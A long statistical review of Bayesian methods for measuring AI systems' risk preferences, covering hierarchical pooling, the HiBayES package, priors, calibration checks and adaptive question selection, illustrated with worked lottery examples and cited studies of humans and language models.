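Converting b_j back to a percentage gives the system's rate in a typical scenario, which can differ from its average rate across scenarios. If b_j is −0.85 and the scenarios' logits have a standard deviation of 2, the typical rate is 30% but the average is 37%. To get the average, the evaluator has to simulate scenarios from each posterior draw and average their probabilities.

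The evaluator must also decide how much each task family counts. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights each domain by how often users are expected to need it. It shares information between the subdomains of one domain but keeps the domains independent. Keeping domains independent is also sensible for risk-taking if an evaluator doubts that behaviour in card games helps predict behaviour in software tasks.

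For a risk parameter, the softmax rule already has the form of a logit model, because it implies logit P(gamble) = κD. The model therefore needs no free probability for each lottery. With D_t(α) as the difference in expected utility in choice t, it becomes

logit(p_jft) = κ_jf D_t(α_jf)

α_jf ~ Normal(α_j, ω²_family) and α_j ~ Normal(ᾱ, ω²_system)

log κ_jf ~ Normal(λ_j, ν²_family) and λ_j ~ Normal(λ̄, ν²_system).

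Modeling the logarithm of choice sensitivity keeps the sensitivity positive. If all the systems are clearly risk-averse, modeling log α as well is better, because plausible values of α span several orders of magnitude. If a system has faced only uninformative lotteries, such as a sure $10 against the coin flip for $100, its estimated α will stay close to the group average whatever it chose.

### HiBayES

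*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a software package for fitting such models. The package comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The researchers say it gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which matters because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

The first compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy across two domains. HiBayES estimated it at 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model averages over domains instead of questions, so it puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Someone analyzing a risk evaluation with 1,000 lottery episodes and 50 agent episodes would have to choose between the same two kinds of average.

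The second use case in HiBayES compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 questions each, using separate levels for models, domains and benchmarks. HiBayES found differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests, because pooling hardly changes the estimates with this much data.

The third study is the closest to a risk evaluation of agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on the 165 tasks of the agent benchmark GAIA, with about 10 repeats per task, giving 11,650 observations. The models usually passed a task every time or failed it every time. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a binomial model. The researchers therefore recommend beta-binomial models for agent evaluations. The same advice applies to risk tests in which a system always gambles on some lotteries and never on others.

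The model for GAIA has terms for the system, the difficulty level, the individual task and the effect of reasoning effort. More effort improved o3-mini's results at all three difficulty levels and o1's on easy and medium tasks. Ten repeats per task were enough for this analysis because the model also used thousands of other observations.

None of the use cases compares estimates from fewer than 20 data points with known true rates, so the claim about small samples rests mainly on the general properties of partial pooling. The first two use cases also have a narrow prior for the spread between domains, with 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the logit scale. Sonnet's two domains differed by about 1.8, but thousands of answers outweighed the prior. With 20 episodes per domain and rates near 50%, the sampling variance s² is about 0.2, so even a spread of 0.2 would give a domain's own data a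 weight of only 0.04/0.24, or 17%. The estimates would be stable mainly because they barely respond to the data. An evaluator with small samples should use a prior that allows for a wider spread.

### Whether nested intervals show equality

Luettgau and colleagues also propose a rule for comparing two systems by their 95% intervals. Under this rule, the systems differ if the intervals do not overlap, and they perform equally if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. If the intervals overlap only partly, the result is inconclusive.

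The last part of the rule is wrong, because a lack of data can produce nested intervals. Suppose system A makes 60 risky choices in 200 episodes and system B makes 4 in 10. With uniform priors, the intervals are 24–37% for A and 17–69% for B. Under the rule, the systems count as equal, although B's rate could be 30 percentage points higher than A's. Testing B on fewer episodes would widen its interval and make the systems more likely to count as equal.

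Two systems can also differ clearly when their intervals overlap. If A makes 60 risky choices in 200 episodes and B makes 82, the 95% interval for the difference in their rates runs from about 2 to 20 percentage points, and the probability that B takes more risks is about 99%. Under the rule, the result is still inconclusive because the separate intervals, 24–37% and 34–48%, overlap.

A better method is to compute the posterior for the difference and compare it with a margin that the evaluator fixes in advance. If the evaluator treats rates within 10 points of each other as practically equal, observed rates of 60 in 200 and 4 in 10 give only about a 41% probability that the true rates are that close, which is too low to conclude that the systems are practically equal. If both systems had observed rates of 30%, a 95% probability that the true rates are within the margin would require about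 160 episodes per system for a 10-point margin and about 650 for a 5-point margin.

To compare two systems with a hierarchical model, the evaluator should subtract one system's rate from the other's within each posterior draw. The two estimates share parameters such as μ, so their errors are correlated, and comparing separate intervals ignores this correlation.

### Beta mixtures for a few runs per scenario

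Sharing information also helps when an evaluator tests one system on many scenarios with only a few runs of each. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) studied this case for pass-or-fail tasks in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. They assume that the model's success probabilities on different tasks follow a Beta distribution or a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. For a single Beta distribution, the probability of each possible number of successes has the same form as the terms of the assurance formula.

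The researchers choose the parameters that make the observed counts most probable, an empirical Bayes method. The fitted distribution then predicts results for more runs than the evaluator observed, such as how often the model would succeed in all of 60 attempts at the same task. The equivalent in a risk test is how often a system would make the safe choice 60 times in a row.

Using the observed rates directly can give very poor estimates of how likely a system is to make many safe choices in a row. A system that makes the safe choice with probability 90% has a 59% chance of making only safe choices in five runs. An evaluator who then used the observed rate of 100% would predict 60 safe choices in a row with certainty, when the true probability is 0.2%.

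The researchers tested the method on 104 model-benchmark pairs with 80 recorded runs per task. They used five runs of each task to predict how often all attempts succeed and how often at least one does, with each measure averaged over every number of attempts up to 60. They then compared these predictions with estimates from all 80 runs. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmarks | Tasks per benchmark | Error with observed rates | Error with Beta mixtures |
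|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, first collection | 30 | 12.90 | 4.84 |
| Competition maths, second collection | 30–53 | 14.77 | 6.55 |
| Graduate-level questions | 3,600 | 13.65 | 1.42 |

The gain comes mostly from sharing information between tasks rather than from the mixture's flexibility, since the selection criterion chose a single Beta distribution in 95% of fits. The advantage disappears with enough runs, and direct counting was more accurate for predicting the result of 10 attempts from 10 or more runs.

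With five runs of each of 30 tasks, the method's 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on average, depending on the measure. All 60 intervals, for 20 models and three measures, contained the estimate from 80 runs. That estimate comes from the same 30 tasks, whereas the intervals also account for a different draw of tasks, so this result is limited evidence of good coverage. In one example with 3,600 questions, the intervals averaged 2.7 points wide. Pooling thus makes good use of a few runs per scenario but cannot replace a large set of scenarios.

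The same method can estimate how much results vary across prompts by treating each prompt as a task. On the knowledge test MMLU, with 300 answers spread over 100 prompts, the estimated distribution of prompt scores was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a similar method that also used only the answers. A risk evaluator could use this to estimate how strongly wording affects a system's choices without running every lottery in every wording.

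### Hierarchical estimates of human risk preferences

Psychologists and economists have used hierarchical models to estimate risk parameters for over a decade, because people tire of answering lottery questions. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, argued for using these models instead of fitting prospect theory to each person separately, as was usual. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that a non-Bayesian version also made individual estimates markedly more reliable than other common methods did.

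Hierarchical models do not always improve on separate estimates. *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation* compared the two methods for people who made risky choices on two occasions. The better method depended on whether the researchers assessed the stability of the parameters over time or the accuracy of predictions.

Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2021), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, reanalysed the choices of 111 people who each answered the same 80 lottery questions. Their model has four parameters per person: one for the curvature of utility, two for how the person weights probabilities, and one for noise. Each person's parameters come from a group distribution, which the model estimates at the same time, for a total of 452 parameters.

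Fitting each person separately by maximum likelihood produced no estimates for 31 of the 111 people, but the hierarchical model produced estimates for everyone. For most of the other 80, the two methods roughly agreed. The large differences occurred where the separate fits gave extreme estimates. Three people had risk-aversion parameters between 3 and 4.5 in the separate fits but below 0.5 in the hierarchical model.

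Gao and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a random subset of questions for each person. They used the estimates to judge how much of the possible benefit each person had gained from a set of insurance choices and compared the results with those from all 80 questions.

| Questions per person | Correlation with the 80-question result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.97 |

These correlations overstate the accuracy of the smaller samples, because the 20 questions are among the 80, so the two estimates share some of the same noise. With 40 questions, the correlation for one probability-weighting parameter was only 0.68. Still, an evaluator can copy the design by giving each system a different random subset of a large pool of lotteries. The group estimate then covers the whole pool, although no system has to answer every question.

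Evaluations of AI systems seldom have 111 participants, however. With five or ten systems, the group distribution is uncertain, so data from the other systems improve each estimate less. Gao and colleagues also warn against using a single-peaked prior if the population has several peaks. Suppose some systems gamble about 10% of the time and the rest about 90%. The model would pull the estimated rate for a system with few episodes towards 50%, which is typical of neither group. Gao and colleagues suggest a mixture model with distinct types for such cases.

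*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2019) shows why the risk parameter should be free to vary between task families. Eighteen people chose between gambles that added or subtracted money on one day and gambles that multiplied their wealth on another, making 312 choices each day. For each person and day, the hierarchical model estimated a choice sensitivity and a risk-aversion parameter η (0 means risk neutrality and 1 means logarithmic utility). The most likely values of η were about 0.15 for the additive gambles and 1.15 for the multiplicative ones, and the 95% interval for the average increase was 0.83 to 1.17. A model with one η per person would have given a value between the two that described neither task.

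### Hierarchical models fitted to language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, applied a hierarchical choice model to language models in bandit tasks, where a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In their main model, the probability of choosing option k is proportional to

exp{β[Q_k + φS_k + ρR_k]}.

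Q_k is the player's estimate of the payoff, S_k is the uncertainty of that estimate, and R_k is 1 if the player chose the same option in the previous round and 0 otherwise. β is the choice sensitivity. The player seeks out uncertain options if φ is positive and avoids them if φ is negative. This differs from risk aversion in a lottery with stated probabilities, because trying an uncertain option also provides information for later rounds.

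For each model and reasoning setting, the researchers ran 300 ten-round games with two options and 15 games of 300 rounds with four options whose payoffs drifted. They compared the results with existing data from 45 and 31 people. In the simpler game, reasoning generally raised φ and brought some models close to the human level. In the harder game, prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to think aloud also raised φ, but it stayed negative.

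The analysis estimates a separate group distribution for each kind of player, so it shares information within a setting but not between language models. An evaluator with many systems could add another level above these groups.

To check the method, the researchers simulated 100 players with known parameters, each playing 300 rounds of the four-option game. All six true group-level values fell inside their 90% intervals. The interval was about ±5% of the estimate for the average φ and about ±22% for the average choice sensitivity. If precision grows with the square root of the number of games, the intervals for these averages would be roughly 2.6 times as wide with the 15 games that each language model played.

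## What the models assume and how to check it

A credible interval contains the true value with its stated probability only if the model used to compute it is right. In the shrinkage example, a system made 12 risky choices in 20 episodes while the other systems averaged 30%, and partial pooling gave a 95% interval of about 29% to 58%. If the system's true rate is 60%, this interval excludes it, and in repeated 20-episode tests the pooled interval would contain 60% only about 41% of the time.

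### Exchangeable systems and scenarios

The pooled interval assumes exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the data, nothing distinguishes one system from the others. If that holds and the true rates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, only about one system in 740 has a rate above 60%. The intervals then have 95% coverage averaged over all systems, but many of the intervals that miss the true rate belong to the rare extreme systems.

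Exchangeability fails when the evaluator knows something in advance that suggests how the systems' rates will differ, such as that the developer trained one system to be risk-averse or that only one reasons before answering. The evaluator can instead shrink each system's estimated rate towards a prediction based on such attributes, called covariates. This requires enough systems, because a regression with three attributes and an intercept can fit five rates almost perfectly even if the attributes are irrelevant.

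Another remedy is to use a group distribution with heavier tails. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom resembles the normal distribution in the middle but gives extreme systems much more probability. With a scale of 10 points, it raises the estimate for a system that made 12 risky choices in 20 from 44% to 48% and widens the interval to about 31% to 70%, which includes 60%. The interval is wider partly because this distribution has a standard deviation of 17 points instead of 10.

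The two distributions also treat outliers differently as data accumulate. Let d be the distance between a system's observed rate and the group mean. When the standard error s is small, the estimate moves towards the mean by approximately

s²d/τ² under the normal distribution, and

4s²d/(3τ² + d²) under the t distribution with scale τ.

With a normal distribution, the pull toward the group mean keeps growing with distance from it. With a t distribution, the pull is strongest at a distance of √3 τ, here 17 points, and then fades, so the estimate for a system far from the rest barely changes. Five or ten systems are rarely enough to tell whether the tails are heavy, so the evaluator has to choose how heavy to make them in the model.

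The evaluator can avoid this choice by reporting the unpooled interval, 39% to 81%, beside the pooled one. The evaluator can also check how far the observed rate of 60% is from the group mean, which is about two standard deviations lower, allowing for sampling error. One such result among 20 systems is unremarkable, but among five it is a reason to doubt that the system belongs with the others.

Scenarios need to be exchangeable too. The models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study became more cautious as stakes rose, so a $10 lottery and a $10 million lottery are not exchangeable draws from the same population. Adding the logarithm of the stake as a covariate accounts for this difference if the test covers the whole range of stakes.

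No covariate can make up for a single narrow pool of scenarios. Helzner used the same 30 insurance claims, or the same 30 gambles, at every sampling temperature, so the effect of temperature might depend on those particular items. Separating the effect of temperature from the effect of the items would take several different pools, and Helzner notes that even a hierarchical model across temperatures could not do it with only one.

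### Independent episodes and an unchanging system

The models also assume that episodes are independent given the parameters. Once the probability of gambling on a lottery is fixed, repeated runs should behave like tosses of a coin with that probability. The assumption fails if the agent keeps notes between runs, or if a faulty tool affects a whole batch. Intervals calculated as if the runs were independent are then too narrow, as in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues.

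The order of the choices can reveal that runs are not independent. In 50 independent runs with a 50% chance of gambling, the system should switch between gambling and not gambling about 24.5 times, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If it switches only 12 times, its choices come in streaks. The evaluator can then clear the system's memory between runs or add a term for each batch to the statistical model.

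A change in the system is harder to notice. Developers can update a model without changing its name, and evaluators can change the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Suppose a system gambles in 20 of its first 100 episodes and, after an update, in 40 of the next 100. The interval for the combined 60 in 200 is 24% to 37%, which excludes both versions' observed rates.

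*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each full configuration as a separate system, even when the model name is the same. An evaluator who does this still has to check for unannounced changes, for example by running the same reference lotteries at the start and end of the test. With 100 episodes at each time, the evaluator has about an 88% chance of finding a significant difference if the rate rises from 20% to 40%, but only about a 34% chance if it rises from 25% to 35%.

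When comparing systems, evaluators should run them in random order. If they test one system in the first week and another in the second, a change in the harness can look like a difference in risk-taking.

### The utility form and the choice rule

A fitted risk parameter describes a system only if the system's choices roughly follow the chosen utility function. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) makes strong predictions at stakes far from those tested. A system with α = 0.01 values a coin flip for $100 or nothing at about $38, which is plausible, but values a flip for $10,000 or nothing at only about $69. Offering the system a choice between a sure $70 and the larger flip is therefore a severe test. If it takes the flip, the evaluator should try another utility function or limit the claim to small stakes.

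To check whether a single α is enough across different stakes, the evaluator can fit the model to one range of stakes and test how well it predicts choices in another. The evaluator can also estimate α separately for each range. If a single α is enough, the estimates should agree within their uncertainty.

The choice rule can fail even if the utility function is right. Under the softmax rule with α = 0.01 and κ = 50, a system takes a sure $10 over the $100 coin flip in about 0.002% of episodes. A real system might do so more often because it misreads the question. To give one such choice a probability of even 1%, κ would have to fall to about 21, so a single slip can make the system look much less consistent throughout the test. A common remedy is a lapse rate λ, the share of episodes in which the system picks at random:

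P(gamble) = (1 − λ)/[1 + exp(−κD)] + λ/2.

With λ = 2%, the probability of taking the $10 is about 1% without any change in κ.

Helzner lists three possible explanations for low choice sensitivity: a different value function, a different random choice rule and preferences that vary within a session. Dislike of unknown odds is another possibility in the urn gambles, because the models did not know the exact contents of some urns. A model with this dislike could appear in the fit as either a consistent chooser with pessimistic beliefs or a noisy chooser. Helzner therefore supports comparing sensitivity within one test design, but not treating a single estimate as a general rationality score.

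### How much the prior matters

With a Beta prior, the influence of the prior on a rate has an exact formula. If the prior has mean p₀ and is worth c episodes, the posterior mean after k risky choices in n episodes is

(c p₀ + k)/(c + n).

The prior's share of the weight is c/(c + n), where c is the number of episodes the prior is worth and n is the number observed. If two evaluators use priors worth 20 episodes each, with means 20 percentage points apart, their estimates will differ by about 13 points after the same 10 episodes and by less than 2 points after 200. The table shows how four priors affect the estimate for a system that takes the risky option 60% of the time.

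| Prior | 6 risky in 10 | 120 risky in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 58% (31–83%) | 60% (53–67%) |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 59% (30–85%) | 60% (53–67%) |
| Based on other systems, Beta(6, 14) | 40% (24–58%) | 57% (51–64%) |
| Based on cautious earlier versions, Beta(2, 18) | 27% (13–44%) | 55% (49–62%) |

Even with 10 episodes, it hardly matters whether the prior is uniform or Jeffreys, but replacing a weak prior with one that carries as much weight as 20 episodes can change the conclusion. With 10 episodes, the last two intervals exclude the observed rate, and only the first two include a gambling rate of two thirds.

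### The spread between two or three groups

More episodes eventually outweigh the prior on a rate, but only more groups can outweigh the prior on the spread between groups. Suppose a system takes the risky option in 30% of lottery choices and 50% of card games, each with a standard error of 10 points. This gap is most probable if the spread τ is 10 points. It would be 86% as probable with no spread, 85% as probable with a spread of 20 points, and about half as probable with a spread of 40 points.

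The estimate of the spread, τ, depends mainly on the prior. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, and the evaluator sets its scale according to how large a spread they consider plausible. The last column of the table uses the posterior median of τ in the shrinkage formula.

| Half-normal prior for τ | Prior median | Posterior median | Weight on a family's own data |
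|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of 5 points | 3.4 points | 3.6 points | 11% |
| Scale of 20 points | 13.5 points | 12.2 points | 60% |

The estimate for card games is 41% under the first prior and 46% under the second. With 20 task families and the same standard deviation between their observed rates, the data alone would place τ between about 4 and 18 points.

A flat prior over all positive values of τ does not work with only two groups, because the posterior cannot be scaled to a total probability of 1. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) recommends a uniform prior on the standard deviation in general, but a half-t prior (the positive half of a t distribution) when there are few groups.

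Gelman also shows serious problems with a once-standard choice, an inverse-gamma prior on the variance with both parameters set to a tiny number ε. Its density peaks at a variance of ε/(1 + ε), so an evaluator who makes ε smaller to express ignorance moves the peak closer to zero, which means complete pooling. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the spread in most settings. Inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals with similar coverage, so the choice depends partly on whether the evaluator cares more about the spread itself or about interval length.

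*Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) repeats advice from medical statistics that, when there are few studies, most of the prior probability should go on small to large spreads and only a little on larger ones. A half-normal prior gives extreme spreads less probability than a half-t prior does. To apply this advice, the evaluator has to convert spreads into rates. With an average rate of 30%, a spread of 0.2 on the logit scale puts systems one standard deviation from the average at 26% and 34%, while a spread of 1 puts them at 14% and 54%.

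### A prior taken from past evaluations

Past evaluations seem a natural source for a prior. Ergun and colleagues built one from 17.7 million public responses for a competition in which a program predicts how often an AI system succeeds on an unfamiliar benchmark after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 outcomes. For each of 301 models, the prior mean is the model's average success rate in earlier evaluations, with every benchmark weighted equally regardless of how many records it has. Models without enough history get the overall average, 50.7%.

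They gave the prior the weight of two episodes, so its share of the estimate falls to 6% after 31 outcomes. They tested this choice by replaying the same outcomes with different priors for 79 system-benchmark pairs. They excluded related benchmarks when calculating each prior mean. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

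| Prior mean | Worth in episodes | Weighted average Brier score | Brier score after 31 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past evaluations | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.174 |
| Past evaluations | 2 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| Past evaluations | 8 | 0.209 | 0.176 |
| Past evaluations | 32 | 0.229 | 0.192 |
| 50% for every system | 2 | 0.200 | 0.174 |
| 10% for every system | 2 | 0.242 | 0.175 |

The millions of past responses did not measurably improve the predictions here. A prior mean of 50% for every system worked as well, and before any outcomes were available, the predictions based on past evaluations scored 0.253, slightly worse than always predicting 50%. One reason is that 46 of the 79 pairs used the overall average. A Beta prior with a mean of 50% and a weight of two episodes is the uniform prior, so for most pairs the method hardly differed from using no history.

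The replay gives good reason to keep such priors weak, since a prior worth 32 episodes still made estimates worse after 31 outcomes. However, the researchers chose the prior weight of two partly by trying values on these same pairs, and they did not test whether the resulting intervals have the right coverage. The method also ignores differences between items and uncertainty about the prior mean.

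Past rates of risk-taking may transfer even less well, because they depend heavily on which lotteries the evaluator offers. A prior weighted as 20 episodes makes sense only if the earlier tests used the same task family and closely related systems.

### Checks before collecting data

A prior predictive check shows what a prior implies for behaviour. The evaluator draws parameters from the prior, simulates choices and judges whether the results are plausible. Suppose an evaluator wants a vague prior and gives the logit of a system's probability of gambling a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Then 77% of the simulated systems gamble less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.5, only 5% of them do.

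Helzner used a prior predictive check to set the prior for choice sensitivity. The original prior had a median of 1, which implied mostly near-random choices for the claims and gambles in the study. Helzner searched 12 alternatives for one under which simulated agents would pick the best option about 76–78% of the time, and arrived at medians of about 20 for the insurance task and 33 for the urns. The check can expose priors that imply absurd behaviour, but the 76–78% target was a judgement about what behaviour is plausible, so meeting it doesn't show that the new priors are correct.

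Simulation-based calibration tests the software that computes the posterior. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced the current form of the procedure:

1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Fit the model and take, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws lie below the true value.

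Over many repetitions, every count from 0 to 99 should be equally common. The intervals are too narrow if very low and very high counts are too common, and too wide if middle counts are. A steady rise or fall in frequency from 0 to 99 indicates bias. The procedure extends the coverage simulations in earlier sections by checking intervals of every width at once.

Simulation-based calibration takes many refits. Helzner ran 999 for the main simulations but only 20 parameter-recovery runs per model and task at the scale of the real experiment. With 20 runs, an estimated coverage of 90% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Measuring 95% coverage to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 simulated datasets.

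The usual version of the check can pass software that ignores the data. If a program returns draws from the prior, the true value and the draws come from the same distribution, so every count is still equally common. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, solve this by also ranking the likelihood of the simulated data under the true value against its likelihood under each draw. The true value usually fits the data better than draws from the prior do, so its likelihood ranks high too often, which reveals the fault.

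Helzner's simulations showed that each parameter can also pass its own check when the choices provide little information about beliefs and utilities jointly. Expected utility multiplies the two, so a consequence with probability 0.5 and utility 0.6 contributes as much as one with probability 0.6 and utility 0.5. Many combinations therefore fit the choices equally well, and a correct posterior spreads its probability over all of them. A test that repeats only the $40 offer would have the same problem because it cannot separate α from κ.

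Helzner points out that even a joint version of the check would not reveal this weakness, because the posterior is correct but uninformative. A joint version would detect errors in how the parameters vary together, which can exist even when each parameter is calibrated on its own. To see whether the data are informative, the evaluator has to compare the width of the posterior with that of the prior and plot pairs of parameters against each other.

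The check is also limited because it averages over all datasets the prior allows. Software for hierarchical models may work well on most of them but fail on the one the evaluator has, for example when the spread between systems is close to zero. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose a version for use after the data arrive and illustrate it with a multilevel model. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the steps. The evaluator draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates new data from each, and refits the model to the real and simulated data together. The original parameter values should again rank uniformly among the new posterior draws.

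### Checks after collecting data

Neither form of simulation-based calibration can show that the model fits the real system, because both simulate data from the model itself. Posterior predictive checks test the fit by comparing the real data with datasets simulated from the fitted model. Suppose a system faces each of 20 lotteries ten times, gambles in 100 of the 200 episodes, and makes the same choice all ten times on eight of the lotteries. If every lottery had the same 50% rate, the chance of ten identical choices would be 0.2% per lottery. Fewer than one in ten simulated datasets would contain even one such lottery, so a single common rate is clearly wrong.

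The model would pass a check on the overall rate in this example, because it was fitted to match that rate. Each assumption needs its own summary statistic. An evaluator can use the number of lotteries with unanimous choices to check the assumption of a common rate, the number of switches between consecutive choices to check independence, and the rate at each stake to check the utility function.

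Helzner compared real and simulated datasets on three summaries, including how often the models picked the most popular option, for each of the 20 combinations of model, task and temperature. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a summary at least as high as the real one, and values near 0 or 1 indicate misfit. All 60 p-values were between 0.32 and 0.66. But these checks cannot rule out a dislike of unknown odds, because the fitted beliefs can shift to account for it and still reproduce the choices.

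Luettgau and colleagues recommend prior predictive checks, but their guide doesn't cover posterior predictive checks. They use the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well each model would predict new data, to choose between models. This identifies the better of two models, but both may still fit badly.

In a prior sensitivity analysis, the evaluator refits the model under other reasonable priors and reports how much the conclusions change. Helzner shifted the prior for choice sensitivity up and down, then widened it. GPT-4o's estimated slope on the insurance task stayed between −22.6 and −30.7, and the probability of a decline stayed near 99%. In every condition, the data had narrowed the posterior for log sensitivity to about a third of the prior's width, so this stability is unsurprising.

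Such an analysis covers only the priors the evaluator varies. Helzner did not vary the priors for beliefs and utilities, and every refit used the same utility model and choice rule, so an error in any of these would affect all the results alike. With two or three task families, the evaluator should expect the pooled estimates to change with the prior and should publish the range. In the card-game example, the evaluator would report 41% to 46% for the two priors, alongside the unpooled estimate of 50%.

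## Choosing the next question and when to stop

A fixed set of lotteries wastes many episodes, because an offer that is informative about a cautious system may reveal nothing about a bold one. An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far. It can also end as soon as the estimate is precise enough, although stopping this way changes what the final interval guarantees.

Bisection is enough for a system that almost never deviates from its utility ranking. If its certainty equivalent for the $100 coin flip is between $14 and $49, the evaluator offers a sure amount in the middle, keeps the half of the range that fits the answer, and repeats. Six offers locate the switching point to within a dollar. But bisection never returns to a range it has discarded, so one early answer that deviates from the ranking can exclude the true value.

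### Expected information gain

A Bayesian adaptive test keeps every plausible value of α and only lowers the probability of those that fit the answers badly. After each answer, the software updates the posterior and asks the question that would reduce uncertainty about α the most on average. Psychologists call this adaptive design optimization, and *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* applies it to choices between rewards at different times.

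The uncertainty of a choice with probability p of gambling, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the choice is certain. Let w_j be the posterior probability of the value α_j, p_j the probability that a system with that value gambles, and p̄ the average of the p_j weighted by w_j. The expected information gain is

H(p̄) − Σ_j w_j H(p_j).

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain, because of noise, if the evaluator knew α. A good question is therefore one whose answer the evaluator cannot predict now but could predict confidently if they knew α. Unlike Fisher information, which is calculated at one assumed value of α, this measure averages over all plausible values.

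This example uses four possible values of α with equal prior probabilities, κ = 50, and six sure amounts offered against the $100 coin flip. For each amount, the table gives the probability of gambling under each α and the expected gain from asking that question first.

| Sure amount | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.04 | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 4.8% | 0.70 |
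| $25 | 98.1% | 99.1% | 87.5% | 0.1% | 0.68 |
| $30 | 94.6% | 94.5% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.63 |
| $35 | 85.9% | 73.8% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.57 |
| $40 | 68.4% | 33.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.36 |
| $45 | 44.1% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.21 |

The $20 offer is a better first question than the $30 offer, even though $30 comes closest to an even chance of gambling, at 54% on average. At $20 the average is 76%, which gives H(p̄) = 0.80. Noise reduces this by only 0.10, compared with 0.37 at $30, because the answer at $20 is almost certain for every α.

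If the system chooses the gamble over a guaranteed $20, α = 0.04 is nearly ruled out, and the best next question offers a guaranteed $35. The next table continues the test with answers typical of a system with α = 0.01.

| Question | Expected gain (bits) | Answer | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.70 | Gambles | 32.7% | 32.9% | 32.8% | 1.6% |
| $35 | 0.47 | Gambles | 52.7% | 45.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
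| $45 | 0.13 | Takes $45 | 40.6% | 57.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| $45 again | 0.13 | Takes $45 | 29.5% | 67.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Two questions all but eliminate two of the four values. Separating the last two is slow, because at κ = 50 their choices overlap.

The calculation also shows the danger of assuming a value for κ. A perfectly consistent system with α = 0.005 values the flip at about $43.80, so it would have given the same four answers and would take the $45 every time it was offered. Each repeat would multiply the odds favouring α = 0.01 over the true 0.005 by 1.6, and ten repeats would multiply them by about 130. A single $40 offer would have distinguished a consistent system with α = 0.005 from one with α = 0.01. The evaluator should therefore put a prior on κ as well as α, and limit how often the software may repeat an offer.

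### Savings measured in people

*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* introduced a method of this kind, which estimates choice consistency along with risk and loss aversion. In one test, researchers replayed the recorded answers of 120 students to 140 questions each. Twenty questions in DOSE's order produced estimates about as close to the final ones as 50 questions in random order did. In simulations, DOSE's estimates were roughly twice as accurate as those from established methods such as price lists, where people mark the row at which they start to prefer the sure amount.

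The researchers used DOSE in a representative survey of 2,000 Americans and surveyed many of them again about six months later. The correlation between the two estimates of a person's risk aversion was 0.45 with ten DOSE questions, compared with 0.26 and 0.29 for two price lists. Some of this gain may come from the analysis, since DOSE models mistakes, while the price-list estimates assume that people switch at the row they intended.

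*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, by Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, tests an adaptive method called DEEP, which picks the question expected to narrow the posterior most around its peak and never repeats a question. In one of the paper's two comparisons, which measured risk preferences, 125 people answered 16 adaptive questions and 128 others filled in three price lists, which took about as long. The researchers used the estimates to predict what each person would pay for eight other gambles. The typical error was $8.40 with DEEP and $12.83 with the lists. Some of that difference may come from the analysis rather than the choice of questions, because the researchers used a hierarchical model for the DEEP answers but calculated the list estimates directly from the rows where people switched options.

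Their second comparison tested preferences between earlier and later payments rather than risk-taking, but it is cleaner because they used the same hierarchical model for both groups. Twenty adaptive questions predicted 150 people's other answers as well as 75 fixed questions did for 146 people, and took an average of 2.4 minutes instead of 4.0.

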